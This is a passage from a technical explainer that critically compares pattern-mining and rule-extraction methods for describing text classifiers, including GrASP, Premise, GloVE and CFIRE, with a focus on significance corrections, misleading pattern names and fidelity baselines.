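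Correcting for 80,000 candidates is still too lenient, because GrASP chose them for having parts that scored well on the same posts. A strict correction would count every pattern the search could have built. With an alphabet of 100 attributes and a maximum length of five, there are about 160 billion such patterns. Dividing 5% by that number gives a threshold that even "edit" would not meet.

One compromise is to use a less strict threshold for short patterns. Webb's method of layered critical values divides the 5% equally among the possible pattern lengths, then divides each share by the number of possible patterns of that length. With five lengths, each gets 1%, so if the posts contained 10,000 different attributes, a single attribute would need a probability below 1 in a million. "Edit" would easily meet this threshold. The threshold for the in-law pattern, which has two attributes, would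 be far stricter because there are many millions of possible pairs.

Another option is to tolerate a few errors. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false patterns among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any false pattern. Hämäläinen and Webb note that researchers often prefer this for exploration, where a false lead does little harm.

All these corrections work from a count of patterns, and many patterns match nearly the same texts. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) explains that Bonferroni misses most real patterns when the count is very large, and that resampling does better. For GrASP, resampling would work like this:

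1. Shuffle the verdicts among the posts, so that any remaining association is due to luck.
2. Run the whole search again with the same settings and record the highest score.
3. Repeat many times, for example 999.
4. Find the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, and keep the patterns in the real list that score higher.

This accounts for both the overlap between patterns and the greedy choices, because every shuffled run repeats them, but it takes 999 extra searches. In *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) present a method that needs only a few resampled datasets. They assign each text a random label instead of shuffling the existing ones, and derive a mathematical limit on how strong any pattern can appear by chance. Their framework covers ordered sequences, but they tested it on combinations of conditions in ordinary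 data tables.

### Checking the patterns on fresh texts

A simpler approach is to search for patterns in one set of texts and test them on another. The number of tests is then the number of patterns on the list, however many candidates there were in the search. For a list of 100 patterns, the Bonferroni threshold at a 0.05 significance level is 0.0005.

The Reddit researchers had 97,000 posts and ran GrASP on 5,000, which leaves 92,000 for checking. If the in-law pattern matched the same share of these, it would match about 515 posts. About 376 of those would be favourable, give or take 20, if the pattern were unrelated to the verdict. If the true rate of favourable verdicts among matching posts were 80%, about 412 would be favourable, which is enough for the pattern to pass the check.

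Splitting a small collection is less effective. With only the original 5,000 posts, each half would contain about 14 in-law matches. Even if all 14 in the second half were favourable, the probability of that happening by luck would be 1.2%, far above the threshold. Hämäläinen and Webb also warn that the result can depend on how the texts are split.

Another reason the held-out texts must contain enough matches is that some scores can rank rare tokens highest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studied features inside language models, ranking them by how much more common a token was where the feature was active. Like lift, this ratio was highest when a feature captured every occurrence of a rare token, however few there were. The twelve features that initially ranked highest depended on tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for the planned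 experiments.

### How in-laws became religion and law

Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues print the titles of three posts that match the pattern. One poster considers throwing out a mother-in-law who fed the dog human food, another helps a sister-in-law less than a sister, and the third is angry about the guest list for a rehearsal dinner. None of the titles is about religion or the law.

The name probably arose because the library chose two wrong dictionary entries. WordNet lists "mother" and "sister" as family members, but also as forms of address for nuns, and it files nuns under "religious", a noun for a member of a religious order. It also lists "jurisprudence" as a synonym of "law". The library chooses between senses with the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose definition shares the most words with the surrounding text. A few chance overlaps can be enough for it to choose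 the nun sense of "mother" when the text means a parent.

The word "in" is missing because it falls in the gap between the two matched words. The name leaves out skipped words even when the phrase needs them to make sense, as it does here.

The lookup estimates word senses separately for each text, so the pattern matches only posts where it assigned these particular senses to both words. Posts where it assigned "mother" the sense of a parent are left out, even if they contain "mother in law". The 28 posts may therefore be a rather arbitrary selection from those about in-laws. Counting the literal phrase "in law" would be a better way to find out whether such posts get more favourable verdicts.

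The English translation can also make a correct sense look odd. WordNet groups synonyms together and names each group after one of them, so posts about someone's "mom" can match "a type of ma". The library counts a word's own group among its hypernyms, so "a type of" may mean the word itself or a synonym. Its templates also drop the sense number, so `jesus.n.01` becomes "A type of jesus (n)". The exported results file keeps the full code, which a reader can look up.

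Common words can get misleading names too. In the restaurant complaint among the sample annotations by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, "ever" has the attribute "always", and "had", as in "had the misfortune", has the attribute "own". A pattern built from the attribute of "had" could appear in a list as "a type of own", which suggests ownership even though the complaint is about a bad meal.

Patterns that look trivial at first can also be informative. Shnarch and colleagues found that the word "any" appeared in many patterns for terms-of-service contracts. In the matching sentences, companies used it to make sweeping statements, such as one denying liability to "any third party".

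Readers can check a pattern's name by reading the texts it matches before they interpret the name. They can read every match if there are only 28, but if there are 1,800, a random sample is enough to catch a badly wrong name. If 30 randomly chosen matches all fit the name, readers can be about 95% confident that at least 90% of all the matches do.

Sparse autoencoders, one of the newer methods, break a language model's internal activity into separate features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that they don't describe those concepts in words, so the descriptions have to come from a separate step, which can introduce errors.

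### Do people find the patterns readable?

Shnarch and colleagues tested this with GrASP-lite, their 2020 version of the algorithm. GrASP-lite needs no labels because it contrasts a new collection, or one cluster of it, with other texts.

The study used 20 spam messages that both GrASP-lite and a naive Bayes classifier had identified correctly. Seven people saw each message with two explanations in random order. One listed the GrASP-lite patterns that the message matched, and the other listed words that naive Bayes associated with spam. Their task was to judge which explanation better clarified why the system had called the message spam, ignoring how accurate the system might be on new messages.

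The researchers excluded one person as an outlier for favouring the patterns too strongly. The other six made 120 judgements:

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the patterns | 64 | 53% |
| Difficult to say | 35 | 29% |
| Preferred the word list | 21 | 18% |

All six chose the patterns more often than the word list, although one did so by only 10 times to 7. This is fair evidence that people like this kind of explanation, but the sample is small, and Shnarch and colleagues call the experiment "anecdotal". They also set the word list's cut-offs by hand, and different cut-offs might have made the list more or less appealing.

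The study measured plausibility, since the participants could not see how either system worked. It also provides little evidence about misleading names, because its descriptions were more helpful than the library's. They included examples of each category and the matched word in brackets. One read "A descriptive word (e.g., happy, 3rd) (750), closely followed by the word 'free'". The number 750 is hardly a descriptive word, but a reader could see that it was what had matched. Someone who sees only "a type of religious" in a table has neither examples nor the matched word. To test the names themselves, researchers could show people a name alone and ask them to predict which texts it matches.

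### Why a pattern may be missing

A pattern's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. GrASP may have found it and then removed it as a near-duplicate. The patterns "mom" and "a type of ma" probably match many of the same posts, and if they overlap enough, GrASP keeps only the one with the higher score. A slightly different sample could reverse their ranking and change which one is listed.

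Another reason is that GrASP discards any attribute that occurs in less than 0.5% of the texts (fewer than 25 of the 5,000 posts) before it calculates any scores. It would therefore discard a word that occurred in only 24 posts, even if all 24 were unfavourable. That word would have a score of 0.009, nearly twice the highest in the published list, and the probability of all 24 being unfavourable by chance would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

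GrASP can also miss a combination whose parts reveal nothing separately, as in the earlier example of "not good". Hämäläinen and Webb include one among their imaginary patients, and their figures imply these counts:

| | Patients | With heart disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with stress | 260 | 100 | 38% |
| Women without stress | 240 | 48 | 20% |
| Men with stress | 240 | 50 | 21% |
| Men without stress | 260 | 102 | 39% |

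Exactly 30% of patients with stress have heart disease, the same as everyone else, so "stress" has an information gain of zero. "Woman" is almost as uninformative, at 0.00006 bits, because 29.6% of the women have the disease. The combination of the two scores 0.008 bits. If these were attributes of texts, GrASP would need both in its alphabet to build the combination. The alphabet has 100 places, so "stress" would be included only if fewer than 100 other attributes scored higher.

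A larger alphabet makes such misses less likely. Shnarch and colleagues used 1,000 attributes for GrASP-lite instead of the usual 100. But that raises the number of candidates from 20,000 a round to as many as 2 million in the first round of growth and 200,000 in each later one. With more candidates, more patterns can score well by chance, so any correction has to be stricter. Significance tests don't help with missing patterns, because they limit false discoveries, and a stricter threshold rejects more real patterns.

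Someone who already suspects a particular pattern can count its matches in each class directly instead of relying on the search. Because they chose the pattern in advance, a single test is enough.

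## How do other pattern and rule methods compare?

Other methods improve on a GrASP list in two main ways, but few do both. Some compare how common a pattern is within each class, so a pattern is not linked to a class just because that class has more texts. Others produce rules that predict the classifier's answers, which makes it possible to measure fidelity, the share of texts on which the rules and the classifier agree.

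A ranked GrASP list has no fidelity because it makes no predictions, but a user could turn part of it into a predictor. For BERT's labels on the Reddit posts, the rule could be "favourable if the post mentions a parent, otherwise unfavourable". By the published counts, this rule would agree with BERT on about 58% of posts. But BERT called 56% of posts favourable, so always answering "favourable" would do almost as well. Fidelity also depends on the base rate, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without the score for always giving the same answer.

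### Premise

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents Premise, an algorithm designed to describe where a classifier goes wrong. It takes two lists of texts, those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong. In the paper's toy example of questions about pictures, "how" and "many" occur together only in questions the classifier got wrong, whereas "ducks" occurs in both lists.

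Premise records only which words a text contains, ignoring their order and grammar. Its patterns are combinations of words and can include alternatives, such as "what" with any one of "color", "colors" and "colour". Premise finds the alternatives with word embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and searches only a word's five nearest neighbours.

It selects patterns by minimum description length, choosing those that give the shortest complete message. Suppose the recipient already knows every text's label and needs to know which texts contain each word. Describing the two label groups separately takes fewer bits than treating all the texts as one group if the word is more common under one label, but saves nothing if it is equally common under both.

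Take the word "edit", which 564 of the 3,650 favourable Reddit posts and 305 of the 1,350 unfavourable ones contain. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*, the two costs are:

one group: log₂ C(5000, 869) = 3,325.6 bits

two groups: log₂ C(3650, 564) + log₂ C(1350, 305) = 2,261.0 + 1,035.4 = 3,296.4 bits

Using separate groups saves 29.2 bits. The word's information gain, multiplied by 5,000 posts, is 24.2 bits, so Premise measures nearly the same association as GrASP. Premise differs in how it treats direction and in penalizing each pattern.

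Premise tests a pattern's direction with a one-sided Fisher test. To pass, the pattern must be more common under the label it is assigned to than chance would explain (p < 0.01). "Edit" could therefore pass only as a sign of the unfavourable class, unlike in GrASP's list.

Premise includes a pattern only if it saves more bits than it takes to state the pattern itself. By the paper's formulas, adding one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 would take about 34 bits here. "Edit" saves fewer than that, so Premise would leave it out, even though the association is very unlikely to be due to chance. With twice as many posts in the same proportions, "edit" would save about 54 bits and need about 35, so Premise would include it.

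Counting the length of each pattern's description also limits repetition. Premise starts with no patterns and repeatedly makes the addition or merger that shortens the total message most. If two words usually occur together, describing them as one pattern takes a shorter message than describing them separately. Once one pattern accounts for an occurrence, covering it with another doesn't shorten the message further.

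In tests on artificial data with known patterns, Premise recovered the patterns with an F1 close to 1, including when one label was much rarer than the other. Two subgroup-discovery programs also handled the imbalance, but one mostly scored below 0.4 and the other mostly below 0.6.

### What Premise found in classifiers' errors

Hedderich and colleagues first tried Premise on two programs that answer questions about pictures. Visual7W, which chose from four answers, was right 54% of the time. Premise associated its errors with the phrase "how many", questions about colour, and positions such as "on top of". LXMERT, a newer program, also had trouble with counting, but Premise found no colour or position patterns in its errors.

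Some patterns occurred in questions that Visual7W answered correctly for bad reasons. Questions about who took a photo were easy because the answer was nearly always "photographer". Many questions about the time on a clock had "unknown word" as the expected answer because the program's vocabulary was too small, so it was marked correct for giving that answer instead of a time.

The other test was on named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations. A neural network scored an F1 of 0.93 on the kind of news text it was trained on, but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, a more varied collection. Premise summarised the network's errors on OntoNotes in 190 patterns. Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time, took several days and produced about 4,100.

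Several of the 190 patterns revealed problems with the labels rather than the network. "Wall" with "Street" appeared because the two collections label such names differently, and "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" because OntoNotes includes Bible passages whose names nobody had labelled.

To test whether the patterns were useful, the researchers drew five training sentences for each of the 50 best patterns, all containing that pattern. Further training on these sentences raised the F1 from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. They repeated this 20 times, and the gap between the two methods is more than eight times its standard error, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the selected sentences may simply have contained more names than the random ones, so a random sample with the same number of names would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment also doesn't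 show that any particular pattern causes errors.

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) summarises the same work and presents a software library for it. Like GrASP, Premise works with any two sets of texts. *What's the Difference?* (2025) applies Premise to a language model's answers to 500 questions to test whether trivial changes to the prompt, such as an extra space, alter the wording of the answers.

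### When neither class gets the credit

A stricter rule comes from Walter, Fischer and Vreeken, in *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search*. Their method, DiffNaps, trains a neural network whose hidden units can be read as patterns, and they designed it for biological data with very many features. By their definition, a pattern belongs to a class only if two things hold:

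- the pattern is more common in that class than in any other
- the class is the most likely one for a text that matches

"Edit" fails this definition for both classes. It is more common in unfavourable posts, but a post containing it is still more likely to be favourable. The rule therefore avoids crediting the word to the wrong class by assigning it to neither.

That is a safe choice for someone who will read the list quickly, but it works badly when a class is rare. The earlier pattern that raised the chance of a claim from 2.5% to 40% would belong to neither class, and most of the other useful signs of claims would also be left out. Premise would keep them because it compares frequencies.

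### GloVE: from single verdicts to general rules

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues set out to explain language models that judge other texts. They tested two safety classifiers, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, which flag harmful text. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which compares the two model families, takes the first token Llama Guard produces, "safe" or "unsafe", as its verdict.

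GloVE builds its rules from explanations of individual verdicts. In one such verdict, the judge wrongly labeled a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful.

1. A separate language model writes reasons for each possible verdict and condenses them into short concepts. Here "distressing imagery" supports "harmful", and "culinary context" supports "harmless".
2. LIME, a tool that estimates each word's influence by running the judge on altered copies of the text, picks out the words that mattered. "Cut off" counted towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" towards "harmless".
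3. A language model checks each concept against those words and drops any that they don't support. What remains is an explanation of the form "harmful because of distressing imagery, despite the culinary context".
4. GloVE collects the concepts from all the texts, links those that came from the same explanation, and groups similar ones.
5. A language model proposes several names for each group. FactReasoner, a program for assessing factual claims, estimates which concepts imply which name. GloVE keeps the name that most of them imply and merges those concepts under it. It then repeats the grouping.
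6. Each concept that is left becomes a rule: "harmful if" the concept is present, "despite" the opposing concepts linked to it.

Only the second step involves the judge. The paper describes the concepts as verified to be sufficient to change the verdict, but the steps check only whether influential words support a concept and whether concepts support a name. No step adds a concept to a text, or removes one, to see whether the verdict changes.

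Oddly, a rule with a "despite" part matches only if at least one of the opposing concepts is present. In another of the paper's examples, a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft counts as harmful because of the weapon, despite the game. Taken literally, that rule would not match a question about building a real weapon, though another rule might.

### Does GloVE do better than a constant answer?

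Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity on seven sets of texts and compared GloVE with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to influential words. They don't report how often each judge labelled a text "harmful", which is needed to calculate the fidelity of always predicting the same label. The last column estimates that fidelity for Granite Guardian from their other figures.

| Test set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE | Constant answer for Granite Guardian (estimate) |
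|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 | unclear |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.81 |

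SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts flagged. GELPE's accuracy was 78 percentage points below Granite Guardian's, and the two disagreed on 78% of prompts, so GELPE flagged no prompt that Granite Guardian missed. GELPE's F1 of 0.35 then implies that both flagged about 21% of the prompts and Granite Guardian alone flagged another 78%. Always answering "harmful" would have agreed with Granite Guardian 99% of the time, compared with 95% for GloVE.

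For the mixed sets, the estimate uses fidelity *A* and the F1 for harmful texts. The share that both the rules and the judge call harmful is:

*h* = (1 − *A*) / 2 × F1 / (1 − F1)

On SafeRLHF, GloVE's fidelity of 0.84 and F1 of 0.87 give *h* = 0.54, so the rules and the judge agree that 54% of the texts are harmful and 30% are harmless. The judge therefore called between 54% and 70% of the texts harmful, and giving every text the same label would have reached a fidelity of at most 0.70.

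GloVE's most impressive figures are therefore its least informative ones. Its 0.95 on SimpleSafetyTests is below the constant answer, while its 0.84 on SafeRLHF and 0.83 on OpenAIMod are well above. One way to express this is the share of the constant answer's disagreements that the rules remove:

(fidelity − constant) / (1 − constant)

For SafeRLHF, this is at least (0.84 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 47%. For SimpleSafetyTests, it is negative.

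These estimates are rough because some of the published figures are inconsistent. On SimpleSafetyTests, the paper reports a fidelity of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.99 for GloVE, but a fidelity of 0.95 limits the F1 to about 0.97. A second table gives the fidelity as 0.99, which would only equal the fidelity of always giving the same answer.

That second table also contains a clear example of how fidelity can mislead. When the researchers removed the FactReasoner check, the rules' fidelity to Llama Guard on OpenAIMod rose from 0.56 to 0.73, but their F1 fell to 0.0. The unchecked rules agreed with Llama Guard only on texts it labeled harmless.

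Gajcin and colleagues count it as a strength that GloVE's accuracy hardly changes when someone rewrites the texts. This can be a fault in an explanation, because a faithful description of a judge should become less accurate when the judge does. When they pasted unrelated content around texts from OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points and GloVE's rose by 4. The two had been about equally accurate before, so they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the altered texts.

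In a study with 18 colleagues, people who saw GloVE's rules predicted the judge's verdicts correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's. The difference was not significant. The researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

### Rules inside the classifier's prompt

Another approach is to have a language model propose differences between classes in plain words, then use data to choose which to keep. *Structured Prompt Optimization* builds a classifier this way. One of its learned rules predicts that a cancer patient will be readmitted to hospital if the disease was unstable at discharge, except when the patient is stable and no treatment has started. That exception would be hard to express as a sequence of word attributes.

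The method starts with no rules and a default label. When a rule wrongly applies to a text, a language model proposes exceptions. When no rule applies and the default is wrong, the model proposes a new rule. After each of six rounds, the program selects up to eight rules from all the candidates so far, based on their performance on 400 labelled texts.

The performance score is macro-F1, the average of each class's F1, minus a small penalty for every extra rule. Macro-F1 gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. In the hospital data, 22% of patients were readmitted, so always predicting "not readmitted" would be 78% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

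Adding the rules to the same language model raised macro-F1 on new texts from 0.517 to 0.597 for the hospital data and from 0.743 to 0.790 for questions about contracts. For predicting from peer reviews whether a conference accepted a paper, the gain was 0.006, which could easily be chance. These tests support the rule sets as a whole but don't establish that each rule is sound.

### Does that make the rules faithful?

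The rules are faithful in one respect because they are part of the prompt. The classifier checks each text against one rule at a time and answers whether the rule applies. A fixed procedure then combines the answers. With two classes, the prediction differs from the default exactly when at least one rule applies. The effect of deleting a rule is therefore predictable, since the prediction changes only for texts where that was the only rule that applied.

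The language model may answer that a rule applies because the text fits the rule's wording, or because the model has already formed a view of the right label. For tasks with more than two classes, the prompt instructs the model to reach its own conclusion first and choose the rule's label only if the two match. Changing a rule's conditions while keeping its label would test whether the wording affects the answers.

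The rules influence the final classifier even less directly, because it never receives them. It is a smaller model that the researchers train on reasoning a larger model wrote when given the rules, and then improve with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. It is also hard to tell from the smaller model's written reasons which rule it followed, because the researchers prompted the larger model not to name the rules.

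The small model agrees with the original rule-based classifier on 85% to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset. This fidelity figure needs a baseline too. For the hospital data, the published accuracy measures imply that the rule-based classifier predicted "not readmitted" for about 81% of patients. Always answering "not readmitted" would have matched it that often, while the small model matched it 87% of the time. The rules usefully summarize what the small model learned, but the model no longer uses them to make predictions.

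### CFIRE

CFIRE also builds general rules from explanations of single predictions, but for tables of numbers. A tool such as LIME first marks the features that mattered to each prediction. For each predicted class, CFIRE then looks for combinations of features that often matter together, finds ranges of their values that separate that class from the rest, and keeps a small number of the resulting rules that together cover most cases.

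Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks across 14 datasets, and its F1 against the networks' own predictions ranged from 0.41 to 0.96. The dataset closest to text was Spambase, which describes each email by 57 numbers. CFIRE reached an F1 of 0.87 on it with nine conditions on average. Anchors reached 0.76 with 22 conditions and took about two hours, compared with three minutes for CFIRE.

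The researchers also checked that each set of rules covered every class and had better-than-chance precision. These checks guard against a rule set that succeeds by describing only the common class.

Rule sets with similarly good fidelity can explain the same model differently. For a network that predicted who would donate blood, CFIRE produced two sets of rules from two different explanation tools. Their F1 scores were 0.899 and 0.895, too close to give much reason to prefer either. The first set used a recent last donation as a sign that someone would donate again, while the second used the time since the last donation only in its rule for people who wouldn't.

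### A measure that ignores bystanders

Fidelity does not distinguish a feature the classifier uses from one that merely occurs alongside it. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) use a different measure, relevance, which is how often the classifier gives the same label to two random inputs that agree on a small chosen set of features. Their method varies the features independently of one another and requires the classifier to label the resulting artificial inputs.

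The earlier spam classifier responded only to phone numbers, which 20% of messages contained. Two inputs that both contain or both lack a phone number always get the same label, so the phone-number feature has a relevance of 1. "Prize" often accompanied a phone number in real messages but would not in the artificial inputs, so its relevance would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the same as choosing no features.

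Drawing words independently makes the samples less realistic, because the words don't form sentences. Testing a classifier by deleting words has the same drawback. Koriche and Bounia's method is not specific to text, so how well it would work on text remains to be shown.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Labels it describes | How it scores patterns or rules | Base rate | Fidelity | Cost |
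|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrASP | Any two lists of texts | Information gain | Ignored when crediting a class | Not reported | Up to about 20,000 candidate patterns a round |
| Premise | Any two lists, mainly correct and wrong predictions | Bits saved, minus the cost of stating the pattern | Compares frequencies within each class | Not reported | A few hours on ordinary hardware for 16,000 sentences |
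| GloVE | A judge's verdicts | Whether influential words support a concept, and concepts support its name | No constant-answer baseline | 0.57 to 0.98 | Several language-model calls per text; total not reported |
| Structured prompt optimisation | True labels | Macro-F1 on 400 texts, minus a penalty per rule | Gives each class equal weight | 85% to 90% agreement between the rules and the final model | About $39 to $50, plus 3 to 6 hours on four high-end processors |
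| CFIRE | Predicted labels | Coverage of each predicted class with few conditions | Treats each class separately and checks precision against chance | F1 of 0.41 to 0.96, on tables of numbers | 4 to 290 seconds per network |
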